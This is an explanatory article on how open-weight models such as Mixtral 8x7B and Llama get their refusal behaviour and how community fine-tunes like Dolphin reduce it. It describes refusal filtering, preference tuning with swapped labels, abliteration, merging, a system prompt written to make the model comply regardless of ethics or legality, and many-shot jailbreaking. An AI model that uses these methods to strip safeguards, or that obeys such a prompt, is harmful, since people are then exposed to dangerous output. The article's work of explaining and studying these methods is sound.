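# Community fine-tunes of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama models, and how they change default behaviour

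## What is an open-weight model, and where does its default behaviour come from?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters other people can download, run and change. Meta's Llama models and Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, are among the best known. Hobbyists and small companies often train these models further on examples they choose and publish the results, called community fine-tunes. Some add a skill, such as a new language or a style of fiction. Others, such as the well-known Dolphin models, change how the model responds to requests that a commercial chatbot would refuse.

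A model's default behaviour is how it responds to a plain request when nobody has given it special instructions, including whether it answers, in what tone, and what it declines. Someone who uses a chatbot on a company's website sees the combined effect of the model's weights, instructions the company places before the user's message, and often a separate filter that checks inputs and outputs. Of these, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. To see what a community fine-tune changes, one has to know what the developer had already put into the weights, which differs a good deal between Mixtral and Llama.

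### Weights and tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. This process produces both recipes and polite refusals.

Meta's first Llama models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, a common method that gives frequent strings of characters their own token (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). The Meta team also split every number into single digits and broke unknown characters down into bytes. Mixtral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

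The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model computes with, and training adjusts them. Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion. At two bytes each, they take up about 93 gigabytes, or 87 in the binary units that many programs display, which matches the size of the file Mistral first put online. The file has no separate part for default behaviour that the developer could lock before release. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change any of its weights without asking the developer. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, so an open-weight release usually includes less than an open-source one.

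### Pretraining gives a base model

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in an enormous body of text. Touvron and his colleagues trained the first LLaMA models only on publicly available text. About two thirds of it came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from sources such as Wikipedia, books and computer code. They trained the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model.

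A base model is trained only to produce plausible continuations of text. It can draw on a great deal of information, but the Llama Team write that it does not yet follow instructions or behave as one would expect of an assistant. Adding parameters does not fix this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on human demonstrations and rankings. Human judges preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

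A developer can influence behaviour a little during pretraining. For example, the Llama Team filtered out websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information. This changes which text the model learns from, but does not teach it to decline requests.

### Supervised fine-tuning, and where refusals come in

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning each example consists of a request and an answer that the developer would like to see. For a request x and an example answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the quantity that training pushes down, called the loss, is

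loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the answer's second token, given the request and the first token. Adding the tokens' log-probabilities gives the logarithm of their probabilities' product, so the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole example answer. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36 and the loss, with natural logarithms, is about 1.02. If training raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the product rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.32. The request's tokens do not count towards the loss. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set the loss on them to zero in *Llama 2*, and the Llama 3 team did the same.

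Nothing in this formula refers to safety, so with it developers teach a chat model to refuse in the same way they teach it to give any other answer. The Llama 2 paper prints two training examples written by human annotators. In one, the prompt asks for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, and the answer is the poem. In the other, the prompt asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the answer is an apology, a refusal and an offer of constructive feedback. Training makes the poem more probable after the first prompt and the apology more probable after the second. If the annotator had written a string of insults instead, the same loss would have made insults more probable.

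The set of examples can be small. Meta's team found that many third-party examples were poor, set millions of them aside, and stopped collecting their own at 27,540. Even if each of those had been 4,096 tokens long, the most Llama 2 can take in at once, the set would have totalled about 113 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the two trillion used in pretraining.

### Preference tuning

After supervised fine-tuning most developers go on to preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, looked at two answers and chose between them, and Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons. The team then trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. Its loss is

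loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. When both answers score the same, the loss is about 0.69; when the chosen answer leads by two points, it is about 0.13. The reward model thus learns to put the answers that people preferred on top. The chat model then learns from the scores. Meta sampled several answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned on it, and in later rounds added a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

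Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. Detailed bomb-making instructions, for example, would be helpful but unsafe. They also excluded every pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Meta and Mistral AI used direct preference optimization for Llama 3 and Mixtral's chat version, respectively. This method skips the reinforcement-learning stage and trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

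Safety training aims to make a model refuse or avoid harmful requests, but it involves a trade-off. For Llama 3, Meta measured both how often a model gave an answer that broke the company's policy and how often it refused a harmless prompt. A model that refused everything would never break the policy, but it would be useless. Meta therefore added "borderline" prompts, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend, paired with helpful answers. It also varied the proportions of safety and helpfulness data, and found that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model for comparable safety. It wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals too. What a chat model refuses, and how, therefore reflects many choices by its developer about policy and the mix of examples. Some of those choices are matters of taste, and a hobbyist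 may well make them differently without wishing anyone harm.

### One request, three responses

Suppose someone types: what should we have for dinner this week? The following responses are illustrations, not recorded outputs.

A base model would continue the text. It might add that the children are tired of pasta and the oven is broken, as if the question began a cooking forum post, or it might write four more similar questions. It could also list sensible dinners, because many web pages follow such a question with a list, and a user can make this more likely by putting a few example questions and answers before the question. A chat model, which has been trained further to answer users, would treat the question as a request and suggest a few meals.

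A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message, changes the response again. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a long one for a cheerful meal planner serving a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers. With those instructions, the same chat model should plan three days of meals, since the user has not asked for two, and cover breakfast, lunch, snack and dinner on a budget. It should then ask whether the family approves, and provide a grocery list only after they do.

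The weights are identical in the last two cases. A system prompt is text at the start of the sequence, and the models follow it because they were trained to. Meta asked annotators to write system prompts and judge how well the models followed them over a conversation. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use a system prompt and what it contains. A company makes that choice on its own service, and anyone who downloads the model makes it for their copy.

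Filters can also run outside the model. Meta publishes Llama Guard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, and its team reports safety results with and without it. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, a French press report from October 2026, Mistral monitors access to its newest model on its own service and automatically blocks malicious requests, and it plans to publish the weights three weeks later. People who run the published weights themselves would not be subject to that monitoring and blocking.

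### Mixtral 8x7B

Simon Willison recounts in his blog post *Mixtral of experts* that Mistral released Mixtral on 8 December 2023 by tweeting a link to the 87-gigabyte file with no explanation, and published a full write-up three days later. A paper followed in January.

The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many parallel sub-networks process each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe 32 layers with eight experts in each. At every layer a small router computes a score for each expert, keeps the two highest and converts them into two weightings that add up to one. The layer's output is the sum of the two experts' outputs in those proportions:

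y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

where E₁ and E₂ stand for the two selected experts and g₁ and g₂ for their weightings. The next token may go to a different pair, and so may the same token at the next layer.

Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, rather than the 56 billion its name suggests, because the experts share the rest of the network. About 45 billion of these belong to experts, based on the dimensions in the Mixtral paper. Each token uses only 12.9 billion parameters, so Mixtral needs roughly as much computation per token as a 13-billion-parameter model, but the machine has to hold all 47 billion in memory.

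Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialise by topic and found no obvious pattern. The router sent scientific papers, medical abstracts and philosophy texts to the experts in very similar proportions. Its choices depended more on syntax. For example, it sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts each time. They did not study refusals, so an expert could still specialise in them, but their results give no reason to expect one.

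Hobbyists had good reasons to want Mixtral 8x7B. In Mistral's own tests, it scored 70.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, against 69.9% for the largest Llama 2 and 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Hobbyists could choose between the base model and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a chat model that Mistral made from it with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

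By Mistral AI's account, neither the base version of Mixtral 8x7B nor the chat version, Instruct, had any moderation built in. In its *Model Card for Mistral-8x7B* (the spelling is the company's), Mistral wrote that the base model is pretrained and "therefore" has no moderation mechanisms. In the *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B*, which covers Instruct, the company called the chat model a quick demonstration that the base can be fine-tuned well, wrote that it "does not have any moderation mechanisms", and looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. In the launch announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), Mistral explained that developers who needed strict moderation could get it from a prompt or from their own preference tuning. It warned that without such a prompt, the model "will just follow whatever instructions are given".

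VentureBeat's *Mistral shocks AI community as latest open source model eclipses GPT-3.5 performance* quoted one early user, Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick, as saying that the model seemingly had "no safety guardrails".

Mistral's descriptions don't establish how often Instruct refuses, which would take testing. The Mixtral paper reports tests for social bias but no refusal rate for either version. Even if a company builds no moderation into a model, the model can still refuse occasionally because some of the example answers in its instruction data are refusals.

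### The Llama models

Touvron and his colleagues at Meta released the original LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. These were all base models with no chat version, so there were no refusals to remove. Anyone who wanted an assistant had to do the fine-tuning, and could decide what it would decline.

Llama 2 followed in July 2023, for commercial as well as research use. Meta published each size as both a base model and Llama 2-Chat, which had the safety training described above. Human raters checked the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, though Meta warns that its content standards probably favoured its own models. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because it lacked time to red-team it (have people attack it to find failures).

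Llama 3 continued the pattern in April 2024, with base and Instruct versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 added a 405-billion-parameter model in July, also in base and Instruct versions. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, covers the family up to version 3.3, with sizes from 1 to 405 billion parameters.

Meta put considerable work into its chat models' refusals and, in the same releases, published base models without them. A person who wants a Llama that seldom refuses can teach a base model to hold a conversation, or start with a chat model, which already does that, and undo some of Meta's work.

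Both families are now old by the standards of the field. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mixtral 8x7B* lists the model as retired from the company's service since 30 March 2025, though it still links to both sets of weights under Apache 2.0. Retirement doesn't affect copies people already have. Mistral's current flagship is Mistral Large 4, a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the company published its weights on 29 October 2026. By Mistral's figures, it scores highest among Western open-weight models on an index kept by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, with Chinese open models ahead of it. If that is right, it outscores every Llama model.

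Mistral has also changed its position on refusals. In 2023 it released a chat model with no moderation, and announced that it had none. By 2026 it was advertising that its new model declines 96.6% of malicious requests concerning cyberattacks, which it calls the highest rate measured among open models. As news.at points out, all these test results come from Mistral itself.

### Never taught, removed, or talked round

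When an open-weight model complies with a request that ChatGPT would refuse, one possible explanation, and the one people tend to assume, is that somebody has removed its safeguards.

Developers did not train some open-weight models to refuse requests. These include the first LLaMA, the base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, and, according to Mistral, Mixtral Instruct. Such a model can still produce a refusal, for instance when it continues a story in which a character refuses. If a community fine-tune of Mixtral complies with nearly every request, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning removed safety training, unless the tester has run Mixtral Instruct on the same requests. The same result for a model built from Llama 2-Chat would be much stronger evidence.

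Refusals can only be removed from a model that has them, such as Llama 2-Chat or Llama 3 Instruct. Someone changes the model's weights, by further training or direct editing, until it answers requests that Meta trained it to decline. The change carries over to any copies made from the modified model but doesn't affect Meta's original. Later users can make those requests in ordinary wording, without special skill.

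A jailbreak does not change a model's weights. The user words a prompt so that the model complies despite its training, but another user who asks plainly still gets a refusal. In many-shot jailbreaking, the user fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with unsafe requests. The Llama 3 team added fine-tuning examples of safe behaviour in such contexts and reported that this largely neutralised the attack, even with 256 invented exchanges. A developer can add such examples when training its next release, and a company that hosts a model can filter such prompts, but neither measure stops a person who has the weights from training the model again.

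Someone who runs Mixtral Instruct without a system prompt is using the default that Mistral shipped. Mistral suggested a moderating prompt to developers who wanted one, but leaving it out neither tricks nor modifies the model, so it fits none of the descriptions above.

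## How are community fine-tunes such as Dolphin Mixtral made?

Most people who make community fine-tunes use the same supervised fine-tuning as developers, but with different examples. In his 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford explained how he picked the examples for several models that seldom refuse. He later made the Dolphin series, which includes Dolphin Mixtral.

### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

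To turn the first LLaMA into an assistant, people needed thousands of example answers to train it on. Writing them by hand is slow, so many groups sent requests to ChatGPT and trained on its replies. Hartford names WizardLM and Vicuna among the chat models built this way.

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, so some of the answers collected from it were refusals. A model trained on those answers learns when to refuse and how to word it, even if its developers didn't intend that. Hartford gives an example from the WizardLM data, a word puzzle in which a spy must hide a short message in a list of quotations about success. The answer is a refusal on the grounds that espionage is illegal and unethical. The puzzle is harmless, but training on this pair makes a model slightly more likely to refuse other requests that mention a spy.

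Hartford's solution was refusal filtering, which means removing refusals from the data before training. He adapted a script that others had written for Vicuna, deleted as many refusals and "biased answers" as he could from the WizardLM data, and trained LLaMA on the rest, following the original WizardLM training as closely as possible. He started from the base model, which had not been trained on the refusals, rather than trying to train them out of the finished WizardLM. He published the results at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. His reasons for wanting such models included writing fiction with evil characters and giving owners control over the software on their own computers.

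Hartford kept the base model and the training the same, so any difference between his WizardLM and the original should come from the deleted examples. His post doesn't test this, though. It describes a single test request, for obscene insults, and the refusal he prints for comparison is from ChatGPT rather than the original WizardLM.

Bias is harder to filter than refusals. A reader commenting on the post asked how to recognise a biased answer automatically, and whether deleting such answers would just tilt the model towards the views of whoever deletes them. The objection is fair, because people mostly agree on whether an answer declines a request but much less on whether an answer about politics is slanted, so a filter for bias builds in somebody's opinion.

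### What filtering leaves out

A data set might contain five examples, each a request with an answer. The first three requests are to name the planets, write a limerick about a cat and correct a spreadsheet formula, and they get ordinary answers. The fourth is from someone who has lost the key to their own garden shed and wants to open the lock, and the fifth is for a threatening speech for the villain in a school play. Both of these get an apology instead of help.

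A refusal filter deletes the last two examples whole, including the requests. In the three that remain, every request is followed by an attempt at the task, and no answer contains an apology. The filter doesn't add answers to the deleted requests, so the model has no examples about locks or villains and has to extend what it learned from the ones about planets and limericks.

Fine-tuning trains the model to make each example answer more probable. Training on all five examples raises the probability of an apology after a request for a villain's speech. Training on only three does not, and may even lower it indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one. If "Mercury" becomes more likely after a question about planets, less probability is left for "Sorry". How far this effect carries over to requests for villains' speeches depends on what the base model learned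 in pretraining, and can't be determined from the data set alone.

A more forceful approach is to add examples in which the answer complies with a harmful request. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models on the sharing site Hugging Face, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced 183 models to data with refusals and similar content removed, as in Hartford's approach, and 454 to data with harmful content added. They define harmful content broadly, including erotic fiction as well as malicious code.

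People filter out refusals with lists of phrases. Lin and colleagues found eight filtering scripts that the makers of 12 data sets had used, and collected 227 phrases from the scripts, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". A phrase list misses refusals in unusual wording and can delete harmless answers that happen to contain a listed phrase, such as a story about a robot that says no.

### Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral

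Dolphin began as an open version of Orca, a Microsoft research model that learned from long explanations written by OpenAI's models. Hartford developed it in the open with a community of volunteers. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* describes him as a former Microsoft software engineer and reports that the venture capital firm paid for the computing. Hartford told the outlet that the firm had no control over the project.

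In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, Hartford describes how quickly he developed the Mixtral version. Mistral put the weights online on Friday 8 December 2023, and people worked out together how to run the model and then how to fine-tune it. Hartford started training on Saturday, before his training software, Axolotl, supported Mixtral. When support arrived, it was for a copy of the weights in a different format, so he had to start again. On Monday Mistral released its own version in the standard format, and he started a third time.

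Much of the data concerned programming. Hartford used a new coding data set he had just put together for another Dolphin model, whose training he cancelled to make room for Mixtral, and added a public one called MagiCoder. For conversation, he added data sets published by other hobbyists. These were Synthia, OpenHermes and PureDove, according to the *dolphin-mixtral* listing from Ollama, a program for running models at home. He filtered out refusals, as he always did, and added system prompts to the examples to teach the model to follow such prompts.

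Some of the data had been filtered before it reached him. Lin and colleagues count PureDove and Capybara among the data sets whose makers deliberately removed alignment content, by which they mean refusals and moralising. Capybara replaced Synthia and PureDove in the next version, Dolphin 2.6. The uncensored models in their study used Capybara more often than any other data set, with 87 models listing it, so one person's decision about what to delete can affect dozens of models whose makers never ran a filter.

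The model card for *Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral 8x7b*, published by Hartford's group, Cognitive Computations, lists seven data sets, three of them for programming. The group also put back some data meant to teach empathy, because users had asked for it. In the card, the group warns that the model will be highly compliant even with unethical requests, and advises people to add their own "alignment layer" before offering it to others as a service, but doesn't define the term. A system prompt, a separate filter or further preference tuning could each serve this purpose, to different degrees.

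This advice resembles Mistral's own for Mixtral Instruct, which was to add moderation if you need it. Dolphin and Mixtral Instruct share a base model. Hartford taught that base model to converse using his own data, so Dolphin never went through Mistral's chat training and he had no safety training from that stage to undo. Even if he had started from Instruct, it isn't clear how much he would have had to undo, since Mistral said that neither the base model nor Instruct had moderation mechanisms.

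### Refusals that remained

Dolphin Mixtral still refused some users' requests. One user commented under Hartford's post that he had tested the model by asking how to get away with killing someone, and it had declined to help with something illegal. Hartford replied that he had trained it on data with no refusals, but that the base model "still has it's opinions" and the user needed a system prompt. The user said he had used one of Hartford's.

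Hartford wrote that system prompt "to maximize the uncensored effect". It instructs the model to comply with every request, regardless of ethics or legality. He found that it worked very well, though traces of it sometimes appeared in the model's answers, and he planned clearer training data about system prompts for a later version. When a conversation begins with this prompt, Dolphin Mixtral's behaviour reflects the prompt as well as the fine-tuning.

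The same complaint had come up over an earlier Dolphin built on Mistral 7B. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Model is not uncensored*, a user showed that the model would not explain how to make an illegal drug, and pointed out that the Mistral 7B base model refused nothing. Hartford replied that "uncensored" meant only that the instruction data contained no refusals. He was training the model neither to refuse nor to comply. Training it to comply would have required many examples of unethical answers, which he was unwilling to give it. He also said he had tried starting from Mistral's chat model, but disliked the result and went back to the base model.

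His explanation is plausible. Pretraining text is full of people declining to help with crimes and warning others off drugs, and it probably contains some of ChatGPT's refusals, which people often post online. A base model given a bare sentence may just continue it. The same model, once fine-tuned to write as a helpful assistant, may draw on pretraining text about how assistants talk. That would explain why the user saw refusals from the Dolphin model but never from the base model.

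The filter may also have let some refusals through. In the answer that the user posted in the thread, the model advises against attempting it, explains the dangers and suggests seeking help with addiction, but never mentions being an AI. A list of stock phrases could easily miss a training example worded like that. Hartford didn't test which explanation was right, and both may be. Either way, "uncensored" on a Dolphin model card describes the data and the makers' aim, and doesn't mean that the model will answer everything.

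### From Llama 3 to the Venice edition

The Llama 3 version of Dolphin 2.9 came out in 2024. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b* lists Meta's base model as the starting point and ten data sets covering conversation, code, mathematical word problems and the use of outside software tools. According to Ollama's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3*, the makers filtered the data to remove alignment and bias.

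Starting from the base model mattered more for Llama 3, because Meta had put a lot of safety training into Llama 3 Instruct, and Dolphin 2.9, built on the base model, had none of it. So if Dolphin refuses far less than Instruct in a test, that doesn't show how well Meta's safety training withstands attempts to train it away.

According to Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 70b*, an error in one part of the data made the 70-billion-parameter version talk too much about its "system message". The makers suggested adding a line to the system prompt to tell it not to. Nobody chose this behaviour or filtered for it, but the examples contained it and training made it more probable, just as training on ChatGPT's answers had made refusals more probable in WizardLM.

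Hartford's group built Dolphin 3.0 on Llama 3.1 and other base models, and shifted the emphasis from "uncensored" to "steerable". Cognitive Computations' model card, *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, complains that companies such as OpenAI control the system prompt, change model versions without notice, apply one alignment to every customer and can see every query. It says that Dolphin leaves these decisions to the owner. The card tells owners to write a system prompt that sets the tone and the rules, because otherwise the model "will act in a default way" that they may not want. The presentation changed more than the method, but the default behaviour became less important because the makers expect every owner to replace it.

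The data had also changed. Much of it came from large public collections released by companies and research institutes, including Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI. The makers used a reward model to pick out good examples and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chat model, to add to them. Models trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers can pick up its behaviour, as WizardLM picked up ChatGPT's refusals. Hartford has also published copies of four of the public collections, each containing between 422,000 and three million examples, with labels that let other people do their own filtering. These copies are on the page of Quixi AI, as Cognitive Computations is now called, while the Dolphin models have moved to a separate account called dphn.

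The 2025 Venice edition departs from the pattern by starting from a chat model. Its model card, *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, describes a joint project with the chat service Venice.ai that aimed at "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B", and the service made it the default for all its users. The card gives the starting point as Mistral Small 24B Instruct, as does OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a listing on a site that passes requests on to hosted models. The listing also describes removing default safety and alignment layers. The makers therefore trained over whatever refusals Mistral had taught the model. The card doesn't name the data they used, so it's unclear whether filtering was enough or whether they added examples of compliance, which Hartford had earlier declined to do.

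The makers of *Venice Role Play Uncensored*, a later model for role-play, started with the Venice edition. They gave it two further rounds of pretraining and then a light round of supervised fine-tuning, which left the model several steps removed from anything Mistral had released.

| Dolphin version | Starting model | Kind of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.6 Mixtral | Mixtral 8x7B | base |
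| 2.9 Llama 3 | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | base |
| 3.0 Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | base |
| Mistral 24B Venice Edition | Mistral Small 24B Instruct | chat |

### Training a small addition instead of the whole model

Fine-tuning all of Mixtral's parameters takes far more memory than storing the weights, because the training software also keeps running totals for every parameter. Few hobbyists have the hardware for this, so most train a small set of added parameters, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA, and leave the original weights unchanged.

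Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method at Microsoft. A language model holds most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. Let W be one such matrix. Full fine-tuning would change every number in it. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows but only a few columns, and A has 4,096 columns and as many rows as B has columns. That small number is the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so every row of the correction BA is a multiple of A. This correction can change every entry in W, but only in one simple pattern, and each additional rank allows one more pattern.

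*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of trained values as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16:

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values, so the adapter trains 1 value for every 128 in the matrix. The example is realistic because Mixtral has matrices of this size in its attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones.

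The product of the two thin matrices, BA, starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training changes it. After training, a developer can add BA to W and save the sum. The result is an ordinary set of weights that runs as fast as the original, and someone who downloads it can't tell from its layout that it came from an adapter. The developer can also publish the adapter alone. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues produced 35-megabyte adapters for a 350-gigabyte model, so a hundred variants would take up about 354 gigabytes rather than 35 terabytes.

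Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is simple even when the model is enormous, which would explain why such a small correction is enough. In their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two did as well as much larger ranks on some tasks, such as turning questions into database queries. They did not test refusals, but switching from declining to answering seems at least as simple as learning to write database queries, and hobbyists have had no trouble using adapters to do it. Of the 562 uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' study whose model cards described their training, 358 were trained with LoRA, 134 with a variant called QLoRA, and only 27 by fine-tuning every parameter.

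### Preference tuning, in either direction

Hartford had planned a second stage for Dolphin Mixtral, using direct preference optimization (DPO) to make it comply even more readily, but he dropped the idea when he found the model was already "quite uncensored".

Refusal filtering only removes examples of refusing from the training data, while preference tuning can directly make refusals less likely by pairing each one with an answer marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this tuning without first training a reward model.

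Their derivation is short. Reinforcement learning of the usual kind looks for a model that earns high rewards without straying too far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. For that goal, the best possible model is already known. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer y to a request x and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward r:

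p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here β sets how closely the model must stay to the reference, and Z(x) rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. Z is hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round to get the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The second term depends only on the request. Subtract the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same request, and it cancels. The loss for training a reward model uses only such differences, so Rafailov and colleagues could put the new expression straight into it:

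loss = −log σ(β log[p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)])

The loss falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to its probability under the reference model grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer. At the start, the model equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β set to 1 for simplicity, the difference inside the brackets is log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss drops to about 0.22.

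Each step of training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger adjustment for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters and tasks such as summarising text and controlling the sentiment of film reviews.

The formula does not define a good answer, so someone has to decide which of the two answers to label "chosen". Labelling a polite refusal "chosen" over a dangerous answer makes the model refuse more, and swapping the labels makes it refuse less. This is why Hartford's first idea for making a model more compliant was a method that developers also rely on for safety training.

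### Merging

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. In the simplest version, each weight of the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in its parents:

W_new = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

If a weight is 0.30 in the first parent and 0.10 in the second, and α is 0.25, the new model gets 0.15. The software repeats this for every weight. Merging needs no training examples and very little computing power compared with training, so a hobbyist can try many combinations in an evening.

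The parent models must have the same layout so that each weight in one has a corresponding weight in the other to average with. It also helps if they come from the same base model. Two fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B start from the same weights and fine-tuning makes mostly small changes to them, so the average keeps part of both sets of changes. Two models trained separately from scratch may store similar abilities in different weights, and averaging them is likely to ruin both models.

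People mostly merge an uncensored model with one that is better at something else, such as reasoning, hoping the result will have both traits. Lin and colleagues counted 14 merging methods. The most popular, spherical interpolation, moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. One role-play model took three rounds of merging and six parents, two of them uncensored. In one case that Lin and colleagues tested, the merged model answered harmful requests at a rate between those of its two parents. Merged models don't have to behave this way, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour or none.

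Merging makes it harder to tell where a model's behaviour comes from. A merged model can lack refusals because one parent model had none, even if the other went through a developer's full safety training. The person who merged them may not have seen any of the training data.

### Quantization

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits so that a model fits on smaller hardware. Mixtral's weights take up about 93 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 23 gigabytes at four bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software has to round. It picks a step size for each small block of weights. If the step is 0.1, the whole numbers from −8 to 7 stand for weights from −0.8 to 0.7. The software stores a weight of 0.234 as 2 and reads it back as 0.2. Different blocks may have different step sizes.

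The step sizes also take up space, and some formats keep certain parts of the model at higher precision. Ollama's four-bit file of Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral is 27 gigabytes, or about 4.6 bits per parameter. According to Hartford, running the model at 16 bits took about two A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. The quantized files ran on a well-equipped desktop computer or a Mac.

Quantization is meant to compress a model without changing its behaviour, so a quantized Dolphin should comply and refuse much as the original does. In Lin and colleagues' sample, compressed models were about as willing to answer harmful requests as they were before compression. Quantization also lets more people run the model at home.

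Quantization also reduces the memory needed for training. An adapter is small, but the model's frozen weights still have to sit in memory while it trains. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of the weights alone. QLoRA reduces this further by quantizing the frozen weights and training the adapter on top. Cognitive Computations used QLoRA for Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral and reports that training took three days on four A100s.

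### Which methods people use

Lin and colleagues examined the descriptions, tags and configuration files of the 11,598 models they had classed as uncensored, and could tell how 11,368 of them were made.

| Method | Models | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | trains on filtered data or on data with harmful content |
| Abliteration | 548 | edits the weights to suppress refusal, without retraining |
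| Merging | 744 | combines an uncensored model with others |
| Compression | 8,647 | stores an existing uncensored model in a smaller form |

The four numbers add up to 11,559, somewhat more than the number of models, so some models presumably appear under two methods. The counts also depend on what makers disclosed. Someone who merges two models and then fine-tunes the result may mention only one step.

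About three quarters of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are compressed copies, nearly all of them quantized and often uploaded by people who did not make the originals. Of the rest, roughly 56% were made by training, 26% by merging and 19% by abliteration. The total count therefore overstates how many distinct models there are. When Hartford wrote his post about Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral, which he had started training in December, other people had already uploaded quantized copies in at least three formats, some of them in several sizes.

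## How little further training weakens a model that was trained to refuse?

Some community fine-tunes, unlike Dolphin Mixtral, start from a chat model that already refuses some requests. In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2-Chat, three research groups reported that a small amount of further training could weaken or nearly eliminate its refusals.

### Three kinds of training data

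In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service without having the weights.

To measure the effect, Qi and colleagues collected 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an answer that violates the policy by doing exactly what the user asked). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. They used the same system prompt before and after each round of training, so a change in the rate reflects the training.

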